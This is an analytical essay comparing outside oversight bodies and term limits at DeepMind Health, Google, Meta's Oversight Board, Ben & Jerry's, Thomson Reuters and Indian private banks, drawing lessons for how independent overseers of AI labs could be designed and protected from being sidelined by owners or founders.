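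Google could have recruited new panel members, though DeepMind's reason has some merit, since a panel built around British hospitals would have needed them to oversee the app abroad. The reviewers had better access to information than the overseers at most AI labs have today, but that access did not help them when DeepMind's owner reorganised the business.

The reviewers' terms also gave them little protection. Under rules agreed in 2018, the company would appoint reviewers for one year at a time, with a suggested maximum of three. The panel's chair and a company representative would nominate candidates, and DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. Huppert had already stepped down under a term limit that the reviewers had imposed on themselves, although the managers they were reviewing had no term limit.

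### Google's nine-day council

Google tried a much broader outside body four months after it announced the Streams transfer. On 26 March 2019 its chief legal officer, Kent Walker, introduced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) described it as an independent body that would review the company's AI projects and plans. Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) said the eight members would meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition, and that Google would publish a summary.

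Google had chosen all eight members. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of employees signed an open letter demanding her removal over her views on transgender people, gay rights and immigration, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. The economist Alessandro Acquisti resigned from the council. Another member, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, made matters worse by remarking, "I know worse about one of the other people," quoted in IT Pro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

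A committee that spent a few months consulting staff and vetting candidates might have avoided the row. But the council would still have had few means of overseeing Google's projects. Four meetings a year is not much for a company of Google's size, and nothing in the announcement required managers to bring a project to the council before launching it.

Axon, which makes Tasers, had an outside ethics board that lasted longer but ran into this problem too. In 2022, without first consulting the three-year-old board, the company announced plans to put Taser-armed drones in schools. Nine of the 11 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Resigning worked as a kind of veto, but members could use it only once, and it ended the board. Axon later set up a new council to advise on a limited number of products.

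### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta's founder accepted a stronger form of independent oversight. The company, then called Facebook, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, and the board began work in 2020. Its members, who include academics, journalists and people from civil society, hear appeals from users who think Meta was wrong to remove a post or leave one up.

Meta pays the board's members indirectly. It puts several years' money at a time into a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the members. They reportedly earn six-figure salaries for part-time work. Meta would therefore need time to cut off a board that annoyed it. It still has some leverage, because the money eventually runs out and only Meta is likely to replace it.

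Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice, for a maximum of nine years. A company representative and the first co-chairs helped select the original members. Now a committee of the board proposes new members after checking their qualifications and background, and anyone can suggest a candidate, including Meta's directors and the public. The trustees formally appoint members and can remove them for breaking the code of conduct, but under the charter they cannot remove a member over a content decision.

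These protections are stronger than those of Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms. Their main weakness is that Meta appointed the board's trustees. A company that wanted a less critical board could start by choosing trustees who shared that aim, although they would have to wait for members' terms to expire or find misconduct before replacing anyone.

Meta is legally committed to carrying out the board's rulings on particular posts. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and how it enforces them. Meta must reply publicly to these recommendations but can reject them. Meta can also ask the board for advice on wider questions, which it can ignore.

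Meta's commitment is "binding" only in a limited sense. Schuett and his co-authors would distinguish between a contract, which usually entitles the other side only to compensation if a company breaks it, and a right written into the company's shares or charter, which a court will generally enforce. Meta's commitment is a contract, whereas the Anthropic trust's power to elect directors comes from its share. If Zuckerberg refused to restore a post, the board would probably have to rely on embarrassing him.

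### Caseload and compliance

The board decides very few cases for a service with billions of users. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists case numbers for 2026 up to at least 47, and some decisions cover two cases. Some of its 2026 rulings concern AI. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake that contained hate speech against refugees. It also ordered Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman.

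Meta appears to have obeyed the Oversight Board's binding case rulings. Particle.news' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years* reports that the board, in its own five-year review, concluded that the company had upheld them.

Compliance with the recommendations is harder to measure. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and groups together the 74% that Meta has implemented, is still working on, or describes as work it already does. Mr Branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025) describes a similar figure, 75%, as "implemented". That is too generous, because unfinished work may never be finished and a recommendation that matches what Meta was already doing didn't change its conduct. The share that did must be lower, but the combined figure doesn't show by how much.

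The Oversight Board's recommendations have led to some real changes at Meta. By the end of 2025 the company had responded to 326 of them, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). One recommendation led Meta to tell more users when it had removed their posts at a government's request. Over a year, the notification rate rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

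### The board's standing since 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with notes written by users. Three months later Meta's Oversight Board criticised the company for acting "hastily" and recommended that it study how well the new system worked. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the board, nevertheless saw no sign that Meta had "soured on the board", according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

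Carozza seems to have been right. Meta later asked the board for advice on expanding the user notes to other countries and, for the first time, let it review a decision to disable an account. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reported that the board raised "serious questions" about due process in that review. Meta kept consulting the board, although Zuckerberg himself had already made the largest decision about fact-checking.

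Meta's Oversight Board acknowledges "frustrations and moments when hoped-for impact did not materialize" in its five-year review, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights told reporters that moderation on Meta's platforms had got worse since the board began. He thought effective oversight would need a much larger and faster body with power over how the platforms work.

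In October 2026 the co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board complained of "recurring enforcement failures" around elections (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta had removed accounts belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, before the midterms, and had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his country's election. Meta blamed technical glitches (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). After Brazil's 2022 election, the board had asked Meta to publish figures showing how well its election safeguards worked, but Meta had still not done so four years later.

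### Independent members with a limited job

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, way of making decisions, and resources. A company can concede a lot on some of these and almost nothing on the others.

| Design choice | DeepMind Health's reviewers | Google's 2019 council | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
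| Responsibilities | Scrutinise one health unit | Advise on Google's hardest AI questions | Judge individual cases and advise on policy |
| Legal structure | Panel appointed by the company | Panel appointed by the company | Separate trust and company, under contract with Meta |
| Membership | One-year appointments, with DeepMind's approval | Eight people of Google's choosing, for 2019 | Three-year terms, renewable twice |
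| Decisions | Advice only | Advice only | Binding on cases, otherwise advice |
| Resources | Budget for outside experts | Four planned meetings | Several years' funding in advance |

Meta gave its Oversight Board generous funding and its members secure terms. The terms protect members who rule against the company but don't expand what they can rule on. The board can order Meta to delete an AI-generated video, but it has no vote on whether Meta trains or releases a model that could generate many more. It also can't discipline Zuckerberg or shorten his tenure.

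Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could have much wider responsibilities, such as commissioning outside tests of a model, receiving complaints from whistleblowers, and delaying or vetoing a release. They also warn that other teams might assess risks less carefully if they expected the board to catch mistakes. Zuckerberg could grant Meta's independent board any of these powers by contract, but nobody could make him keep granting them, because he can replace the directors who would have to renew or enforce the contract.

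### The case for a narrow binding remit

There is a good argument that Meta was right to start small. Google's council could in principle discuss almost anything the company did with AI, but it produced nothing. The DeepMind Health reviewers produced two thoughtful reports and some useful changes. Meta's board has made binding decisions every year since 2021, and its recommendations get more attention because they are tied to actual cases.

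A narrow ruling is also easy to check, since anyone can see whether a post is back up, while it is much harder to tell whether a company has "considered" advice about its research priorities. A founder is more likely to accept binding decisions when little is at stake in each one. A board that starts with small cases can build staff, precedents and a reputation that make it harder to abolish. The move from posts to accounts suggests that the board's remit can grow.

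The low cost is also the main reason to doubt that Meta's approach would work at an AI lab. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a frontier model by three months could cost a lab billions of dollars and let competitors catch up. Meta's compliance on posts is therefore weak evidence of how any founder would respond to an order to delay a model. A successful small board could even do some harm if it led the public to believe that the larger decisions also had independent oversight.

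A lab could still borrow the method by letting an outside board decide before each release whether the model has passed the tests in the lab's published safety framework, and agreeing to hold the model back if it hasn't. OpenAI's safety committee already does something similar, and the company complied when the committee asked for two delays. The contract would also have to stop managers from rewriting the tests after an unwelcome ruling, because otherwise a founder could obey every ruling and still release any model. It could, for example, delay any weaker standard until the following model.

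## Ben & Jerry's: a term limit that emptied an independent board

Meta's Oversight Board caps its members' service at nine years, a limit Meta set before anyone joined. In December 2025, the owner of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's imposed the same cap on that company's independent board and counted the years directors had already served toward it. Less than six weeks later, the board had no independent directors left. Reformers usually want term limits to make powerful people easier to replace, but here the owner used one to remove its overseers.

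### A board that chose its own successors

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through dual-class shares after it went public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen by almost half from its peak, which attracted buyers. Cohen and a group of investors offered $38 a share to take the company private, but Unilever, the British consumer goods group, offered $43.60 and bought the company in 2000, as van den Hoek recounts in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (2025).

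To win the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board of 11 seats. It filled two, one with the chief executive it appointed. Independent directors serving one-year terms held the other nine. Each year a majority of them named the candidates for their own seats, and Unilever, as the only shareholder, had to elect them. It could remove an independent director only if most of the independent directors asked it to in writing. The agreement set no limit on how often they could renew each other's terms.

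These directors had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. They could block the chief executive's decisions on new products, product standards, marketing and the use of the trademark. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and chose the chief executive after consulting the board. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that every employee therefore reported, directly or indirectly, to someone Unilever had picked. The board had no staff to carry out its decisions.

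Unilever's chief counsel at the time thought the board's permanence set the deal apart. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said, as quoted in the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief that the charitable Ben & Jerry's Foundation filed jointly with the company's directors. For two decades, Unilever and the board settled their disputes in private. In 2008, for example, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after the board objected.

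### The decision on Israeli-occupied territory

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held the licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the territory Israel occupies. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, passed a resolution to end sales in Israeli settlements there. A year later Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not agreed to that promise, and they said so to NBC.

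More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or dealing with companies that boycott Israel. At least six of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's shares. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was buying into Unilever, urged the company's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz later joined Unilever's board.

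Unilever also lost almost $10 billion in market value within a short period in 2021, and Jope announced his retirement the next year. Fried and Reiter list both among the harms from the dispute, but the connection is weaker than they suggest. Unilever published disappointing results at about the time its value fell, and the news story they cite for the fall attributes it to commodity prices in the headline. The headline they cite for Jope's departure mentions Peltz's arrival and a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed bid for part of the drug company GSK.

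In June 2022, six months before Zinger's licence would have ended, Unilever settled a lawsuit he had brought by giving him the Israeli business outright, with rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted five to two to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees against. They settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's reasonable consent, and agreed to support Palestinian almond farmers. The directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of withholding money and blocking statements about Gaza, and later added a complaint about criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's.

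Some Unilever shareholders also sued, arguing that the company should have told them about the 2020 resolution. They lost because the judge found that Unilever had kept operational control over whether to carry it out, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*. The directors could vote to end sales but could not end them without Unilever's cooperation.

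### Six directors gone in six weeks

Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Nine days later Ben & Jerry's announced that directors who had served more than nine years could not be re-elected in 2026. Mittal, a director since 2007, had to leave at once, while Daryn Dodson and Jennifer Henderson could stay until the end of the month, BNN Bloomberg reported.

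The term limit directly caused only half of the departures. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the three remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. The directors' lawyers said the code would have given Magnum control over their personal phones. By late January six of the eight sitting directors had gone, leaving two with links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

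The last three independent directors could have rebuilt the board by naming successors to the colleagues whom the term limit barred. The independent directors had already chosen Chris Miller, who used to run the company's social mission work. Their brief alleges that Magnum's chief executive, Peter ter Kulve, called the appointment "excellent news", and that days later Magnum used the new bylaws to keep Miller out. After the last three resigned, nobody had the right to nominate successors.

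The company gave a reasonable justification for the limit, saying it would match Magnum's own rules and standard governance codes, according to The Shelby Report. Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Jochanan Senf, promised more transparency and accountability. Britain's corporate governance code does treat more than nine years' service as a reason to question a director's independence. A board that picks its own members and never has to replace them can also become insular.

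Magnum later made that accusation directly in counterclaims filed in September 2026, alleging that Mittal had appointed friends over independent candidates, mistreated colleagues and channelled about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Her lawyers called this character assassination in response to her advocacy for Palestinian rights, and she is suing for defamation. Magnum's allegations remain unproven. If Mittal did favour friends, a term limit would be a sensible remedy, but that would not settle whether Magnum had the right to impose it.

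The directors think the governance codes were a pretext. According to their brief, ter Kulve told the previous chief executive of Ben & Jerry's in February 2024 to fix the board and said, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." They also note that Unilever never claimed in 25 years that such a limit applied. Cohen called the removals a "blatant power grab" in a statement quoted in Dairy Business MEA's *Ben & Jerry's enforces term limits, removes three board members* (2025). Greenfield had resigned from the company in protest that September.

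A group of Magnum shareholders also asked how the company would preserve the board's independence and argued that the conflict could damage the brand, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Cohen is campaigning for Magnum to sell Ben & Jerry's to more socially minded owners and had gathered more than 200,000 signatures by August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported.

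### Removal or disqualification

The merger agreement forbids the owner to remove an independent director unless most of the independent directors ask for it. Magnum argues that it removed no one, that it lawfully amended the bylaws to change who could serve, and that the directors had waived their right to object. The directors reply that disqualifying someone amounts to removing them. They add that the agreement already defines an "Ineligible Director" and sets no maximum length of service.

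One-year terms made it easier for Magnum to present the departures of Dodson and Henderson as a decision not to re-elect them, because their terms were about to expire anyway. But the agreement obliges the owner to elect the candidates the independent directors choose, so the directors appear to have the better case based on its wording.

Federal judge Kevin Castel has not decided that question. In August 2026 he dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the merger agreement gave the directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over appointments and removals. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and Just Food reported that Magnum acknowledged the judge had not ruled on the merits of the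 surviving claims.

Five days after the ruling, the company announced three new independent directors: the civil rights lawyer Nora Benavidez, the economic equality campaigner Michael McAfee, and Eva Schulte, who runs an environmental group. It had found them through a recruitment agency, according to ESG Post's *Ben & Jerry’s appoints three independent directors to strengthen social mission governance*. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had added them improperly, while its spokeswoman said the appointments followed the merger agreement. Their careers suggest they may well speak their minds, but they know how their predecessors left. If the former directors win in court, they will be challenging a board that has been at work for some time.

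### Who may change a term rule

Nine years is a generous limit, and few people would have objected if Unilever and the founders had agreed on it in 2000. The trouble was that Magnum wrote the rule and counted the years sitting directors had already served. If Magnum had started counting in December 2025, nobody would have reached the limit until December 2034. It could also have retired one long-serving director a year, starting with Mittal, and let the remaining directors choose each replacement. Either method would have renewed the board without giving Magnum control of it.

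The Ben & Jerry's case complicates the idea of counting years already served so that a term limit at an AI lab takes effect sooner. An independent board could use such a rule to limit the founder it oversees, but a founder able to apply it to the board could remove the most experienced members in a single day. A lab's charter therefore needs separate rules for the chief executive's term and the overseers' terms, and the chief executive should have no power to amend either.

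The other protections at Ben & Jerry's had similar gaps.

| What the independent directors had | How the owner got round it | What might have closed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from removal by the owner | Magnum changed who was eligible to serve | A definition of removal that includes disqualification |
| The right to name their successors | Magnum refused to seat Miller, then filled the empty board | An outside body that appoints directors if no independent ones remain |
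| Power over the use of the trademark | Unilever gave Zinger the Israeli business | A veto on transferring the business as well as on licensing the brand |
| Responsibility for the social mission | The chief executive controlled the staff and website | Staff and a publishing channel of their own |

The third gap is particularly relevant to AI because a lab's managers might get around an overseer's veto on releases by licensing the model to a partner or moving it to a subsidiary that the veto didn't cover. Overseers would also need money for lawyers and an explicit right to sue in their own name, because Ben & Jerry's directors spent much of their case arguing about whether they could bring it.

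Giving overseers a veto over changes to their own terms would have stopped Magnum, but it would also let a complacent board stay indefinitely. A fairer arrangement would apply new limits only to people appointed after the change, and require consent from someone independent of both the company and the board, such as a court or an attorney general. California's attorney general already gets notice of some changes at OpenAI, which is a weaker check than requiring consent.

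### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter see the Ben & Jerry's board as a warning about mission guardians such as OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees. They worry that such guardians might do too much, whereas critics usually expect them to give in to the profit motive and do too little.

Fried and Reiter argue that investors can judge a manager by profits, but a mission such as benefiting society is too open-ended for a company to pay its guardians by how well they achieve it. Investors cannot replace the guardians either, so nothing forces the guardians to change course when a plan is failing. The guardians may therefore harm both investors and their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Their first example is Ben & Jerry's, whose directors wanted the ice cream out of the occupied territory, but Zinger ended up with a permanent right to sell it there. Their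 second is OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman.

Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The paper is sometimes harder on the directors than the documents warrant. It describes the company's historical mission as a short list of causes, such as sustainable farming and philanthropy, and concludes that the Israeli-Palestinian conflict lay outside it. But the mission statement in the company's articles, which van den Hoek quotes, also includes eliminating injustice in "international communities" and supporting nonviolent ways to achieve peace. The directors' reading was therefore not absurd, though it was open to dispute because the same statement includes the word "nonpartisan", which supports Fried and Reiter's view.

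Blaming the directors alone for their plan's failure is also odd, since Unilever made the deal with Zinger without their consent. Fried and Reiter suggest in a footnote that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. If so, one remedy would be to define guardians' powers more clearly, without necessarily reducing them.

For AI labs, the two kinds of trouble do not deserve equal weight. Fried and Reiter accept that AI could pose a major threat to humanity. If guardians stopped a model that would have killed many people, they would have done their job even if investors lost everything. The serious objection is that guardians might fail to reduce the danger or even increase it, for example by provoking a fight, losing it and leaving less cautious people in charge. Fried and Reiter also expect labs without guardians to take whatever opportunities a more cautious lab gives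 up.

Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will again choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They expect future adopters to copy Anthropic's supermajority failsafe, which they call a "kill switch", and concede that it makes guardians less able to protect the mission. Under such a failsafe, Unilever, as the only shareholder, could have met any threshold alone and dissolved the Ben & Jerry's board in the first week of the 2021 dispute. Magnum's term limit worked much like a kill switch that the founders had never agreed to. With a published threshold, overseers, staff and investors would at least know in advance how the arrangement could end.

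### A study that found the board resilient

Elise-Aimee van den Hoek, then a law student at New York University, reached a more favourable verdict in spring 2025. She compared Ben & Jerry's with OpenAI and the classified advertising site Craigslist. She found that formal control, such as the power to decide who sits on a board, had been "surprisingly resilient" in preserving the social mission and had worked much better than promises about how the parent company would behave.

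The evidence at the time supported her. The board had lasted a quarter of a century, including almost four years of open conflict with an owner many times the size of Ben & Jerry's, whereas OpenAI's board survived its own conflict for five days. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that the owner treated the directors as beyond its control for more than four years.

Magnum's term limit came only months later, and it showed that the independent directors had relied on a promise rather than control. They could name their successors, but those people took their seats only if the owner kept its promise to elect them. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, has its own share and elects directors with it. Van den Hoek had noticed a related gap in the merger agreement, which contained no procedure for adapting the governance structure to later changes. Magnum used the bylaws when it wanted a different board.

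Van den Hoek's broader conclusion has held up better. She thought the founders had determined the company's future when they sold it in 2000, and she advised others with a social purpose to keep control. At an AI lab, however, that advice would protect a founder's mission but leave nobody able to overrule the founder.

### The trustees of Thomson Reuters

When the news agency Reuters went public in 1984, it set up something very similar to the guardians who can override investors at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried and Reiter claim in their abstract that only Ben & Jerry's had used such guardians before those two companies. Reuters issued a single "founders share" to a separate company, now called the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, whose directors act as trustees. They protect principles, dating from 1941, that commit Reuters to independence, integrity and freedom from bias, and forbid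 any one interest or faction to control it.

The trustees don't edit the news or appoint the chief executive. Their share normally gives them no say in the business, but it can outvote all the other shares if someone tries to weaken the principles or threatens to take control of the company. Trustees generally serve five-year terms, up to 15 years in total. A nominating committee that includes judges of the European Court of Human Rights and representatives of press associations vets candidates before the trustees appoint them. The trustees therefore have much longer terms than the directors of Ben & Jerry's had, and less freedom to appoint friends.

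Fried and Reiter could answer that Thomson Reuters falls outside their definition. The body of their paper limits the claim to missions that people understood from the start to be sharply at odds with investors' interests, so it excludes Hershey and Novo Nordisk, which mission-driven bodies also control. Customers pay for reliable news, so the trustees' principles usually help the business. But the ban on control by a single interest could cost shareholders a great deal by blocking a takeover at a high price. The claim in the abstract is therefore too broad. The narrower version is easier to defend, but it leaves out many of the arrangements that have worked quietly, which makes guardians look more dangerous than they may be.

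The Reuters trustees have not had a perfect record as guardians either. Reuters once barred any holder from owning 15% or more of its shares. When the Canadian company Thomson wanted to buy Reuters, the trustees agreed to an exception for the Thomson family, whose holding company owned a majority of the combined business after the 2008 merger. The family promised to support the principles, and the trustees may have been right that Reuters would be safer with a rich and patient owner. But someone who expected guardians to do too little would also have predicted this exception.

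An AI lab could copy the trustees' narrow veto and apply it to changes in its safety rules and its overseers' terms. The veto wouldn't stop a dangerous training run, so the lab would still need someone who could. But if trustees with a similar share at Ben & Jerry's could have blocked bylaw changes, Magnum would have had to negotiate its term limit with them.

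## Indian banks: a legal limit on how long founders may run them

Since 2021, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, has normally barred anyone who founded a private bank or holds a large stake in one from running it for more than 12 years. Founders cannot use their votes to override the limit, because the regulator sets it. At Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, the owner wrote the term limit and used it against its overseers.

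### The limits

The Reserve Bank of India's April 2021 circular, *Corporate Governance in Banks*, covers private banks and the Indian subsidiaries of foreign banks. Indian rules call a founder or controlling owner a "promoter".

| Post | Longest total service | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive or other executive director | 15 years | Can return after three years away |
| The same posts, held by a promoter or major shareholder | 12 years | The Reserve Bank can allow up to 15 in "extraordinary circumstances" |
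| Non-executive director | 8 years | Can return after three years away, or join another bank's board at once |

During the three years away, a former chief executive may not work for the bank or its sister companies in any capacity, even indirectly. Otherwise, they could spend those years as a powerful adviser and then return to the job.

Non-executive directors have a shorter term limit than founders, so a founder who runs a bank for 12 years will outlast all the non-executive directors who were on the board at the start. This would be a poor design for a lab whose board was the only check on its chief executive. Indian banks have a second check in the Reserve Bank, which must also approve the chief executive and has no term limit.

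The Reserve Bank first proposed a stricter rule in June 2020, which would have limited promoters to ten years and other chief executives to 15, Business Standard reported. The Reserve Bank wanted to separate the ownership of banks from their management, and it thought a decade was long enough for a founder to stabilise a bank and hand it to professionals. The final rule raised the limit for promoters to 12 years and let the Reserve Bank allow three more. BloombergQuint's *RBI Caps Private Bank CEO Tenure At 15 Years* linked the new rules to a series of "accidents" at private banks. When a promoter seeks reappointment, the Reserve Bank also considers whether the promoters have reduced their shareholding on schedule.

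The limits have not changed since. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) repeated them in a consolidated set of directions in November 2025. Further amendments took effect in October 2026, but *RBI directs bank boards to sharpen strategic focus, effective Oct 2026* (Jain, 2026) reports that these concern how boards spend their time. The draft amendments, reproduced in TaxGuru's *RBI invites comments on Draft Reserve Bank of India (Governance) Amendment Directions* (2026), did not change the tenure limits.

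### Approval every few years

A private bank needs the Reserve Bank's consent before it appoints or reappoints a chief executive. It must apply six months ahead for a reappointment. To appoint someone new, it must submit at least two names, in order of preference, four months before the incumbent's term ends. Reappointments normally last three years, so a founder who served the full 12 years would probably need the regulator's approval about four times. These reviews may matter more than the cap, since they come much sooner and let the regulator act on what it has learned about the bank.

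A bank also needs the regulator's consent to amend its articles of association, and it must request that consent before showing shareholders the draft. Magnum could not have changed the Ben & Jerry's bylaws so quickly under a similar rule.

The directions give a bank's chief risk officer protections similar to those Caputo proposes for safety staff at AI labs. The officer serves a fixed term that only the board can end early, and the bank must report any early removal to the Reserve Bank. The officer cannot have sales targets or hold a second job in the bank. If the officer reports to the chief executive, the board's risk committee must meet the officer without the chief executive present at least once a quarter.

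The rules on access to information are surprisingly restrictive, though. Non-executive directors must ask management for what they need and may not summon individual officers. This makes the private meeting with the risk officer valuable, as well as the Reserve Bank's inspectors, who can examine the bank's books.

### Kotak Mahindra Bank

Uday Kotak had run Kotak Mahindra Bank since 2003, so by April 2021 he had already passed both limits. The circular let chief executives in his position finish the term the Reserve Bank had last approved, and his ran until December 2023. This avoided a sudden departure, but it meant that the 12-year rule ended his tenure only after more than 20 years.

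Kotak left four months early, on 1 September 2023. The chairman and the joint managing director also had terms ending that December, and Kotak said he wanted a smooth transition "by sequencing these departures" (quoted in The Tribune, 2023). AI labs could have even more leaders leaving at once. Anthropic's seven founders all started in 2021, so a cap that covered every senior executive could force out several of them in the same year.

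Kotak, who held 26% of the bank, became a non-executive director immediately after stepping down as chief executive, according to National Herald's *Uday Kotak steps down as MD & CEO of Kotak Mahindra Bank*. His new term was five years, and he did not have to retire by rotation, the usual process by which some directors stand for re-election each year (Board Stewardship's *Uday Kotak, MD and CEO of Kotak Mahindra Bank Steps Down* (2023)).

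This is hard to reconcile with the three-year ban on any association with the bank. The ban may apply only to people who want to return as chief executive, because it appears in the paragraph on reappointment. If so, a founder who gives up the top job for good can keep a seat on the board that supervises their successor. A lab that wanted its founder to give up control would have to rule this out explicitly.

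The choice of successor partly made up for this. Most observers expected the job to go to an insider, probably K. V. S. Manian. The Reserve Bank instead approved Ashok Vaswani, who had spent most of his career abroad at banks such as Citigroup and Barclays. According to Euromoney's *RBI picks outsider to run Kotak*, the bank had submitted one internal and one external name, and the regulator was thought to have told it that a list of only insiders would be unacceptable. The bank's interim chief executive, Dipak Gupta, said simply that the board had recommended Vaswani and the Reserve Bank had approved him (Outlook Business' *RBI Approves Ashok Vaswani's Appointment As Kotak Mahindra Bank's CEO & MD*).

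Both accounts could be true, since a board can recommend someone it would not have considered without pressure. Dunya News' *India Kotak Mahindra Bank gets cenbank nod to appoint Ashok Vaswani* reported that analysts had worried Kotak would overshadow a successor from inside the bank. An outsider owed him less, but Kotak was still a director and his family the largest shareholder.

The bank looked healthy at the handover. Profit had risen 19% in the last full year, to about $1.8 billion, and bad loans net of provisions were 0.37% of the total, according to Euromoney's *India* (2023). But in April 2024, less than four months after Vaswani started, the Reserve Bank barred the bank from signing up customers online and from issuing new credit cards. The regulator cited weaknesses that its inspectors had found in the bank's computer systems in 2022 and 2023, while Kotak was still in charge. The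 ban lasted until February 2025.

Vaswani later described a harder job than those accounts suggested. He said he had to build a whole new management team and repair the bank's personal loan, credit card and microfinance businesses (Moneycontrol Hindi, 2026). Gupta had played down the risk that senior people would leave after an outsider was appointed, but Manian resigned in April 2024 and went on to run another bank.

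In June 2026 Vaswani announced that, for personal reasons, he would leave when his first term ended that December. The bank's shares fell by up to 3% on the next trading day (Moneycontrol Hindi, *Kotak Mahindra Bank Share Price*, 2026). This time the bank proposed two internal candidates (VCCircle, *Kotak Mahindra Bank recommends two internal candidates for CEO*, 2026), though one of them, Anup Saha, had joined only in January. The Reserve Bank approved Saha for three years from January 2027 (Kochuveedan, *RBI approves Anup Saha as Kotak Bank CEO for 3 years*, 2026). He will be the bank's second new chief executive in three years, after one person had run it for two decades.

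### Yes Bank

Rana Kapoor's departure from Yes Bank came before the tenure rule and was much less orderly. Kapoor co-founded the bank and had run it since 2004. In 2018 the board and shareholders backed him for another three years, but that September the Reserve Bank allowed him to stay only until the end of January 2019. Yes Bank's shares lost more than a quarter of their value in a day.

The regulator had reasons for concern about Yes Bank. Its inspectors had concluded that the bank's bad loans in March 2016 were more than six times what it had reported, and they found another large understatement the following year. The bank's lending also roughly doubled between March 2016 and March 2018.

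Kapoor's successor, Ravneet Gill, came from Deutsche Bank and soon set aside much more money for loans that might not be repaid. Yes Bank announced its first quarterly loss in April 2019 and then failed to raise enough capital. In March 2020 the Reserve Bank replaced the board and limited most withdrawals to 50,000 rupees, then about $680. Yes Bank reported a loss of roughly $2.5 billion for the last quarter of 2019. A group of lenders led by the State Bank of India, including Kotak Mahindra Bank, put in new capital. Police agencies accused Kapoor of taking bribes in return for loans, which he denies.

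### Whether a forced exit exposes problems or comes too late

Inspectors had already found Yes Bank's understated bad loans while Kapoor was still in charge. His successor had less reason to defend the old loans, and the published accounts soon looked much worse. But by then the bank had lent a great deal more money, and changing the chief executive did not save it.

If the 12-year limit had existed from the start, Kapoor would have had to leave in about 2016, close to when inspectors first disputed the bank's accounts for that period and before most of the later growth in lending. That is the strongest argument from this case for a fixed limit. A regulator with discretion needs time to notice a problem, believe its inspectors and confront a popular founder, whereas a limit takes effect on a known date. An earlier exit might still have achieved little if Kapoor had chosen a loyal successor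 and kept his influence.

Losses that appear after a change of leader also call for caution. New chief executives often prefer to report bad news early, because they can blame their predecessor and will look better when results improve. Yes Bank's collapse suggests that its losses were real. Vaswani's comments about repairing Kotak's loans are harder to interpret, because some of those loans may have gone bad after he arrived, and a departing executive has an interest in describing what he inherited as difficult.

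The computer problems at Kotak are better evidence that something had gone wrong under the founder, but again inspectors found them before he left. At both banks, a regulator with access to internal records knew about serious weaknesses while the accounts available to outsiders still looked respectable. A lab that adopted the term limit without the inspections would leave out the part of the Indian system that reveals more about such weaknesses.

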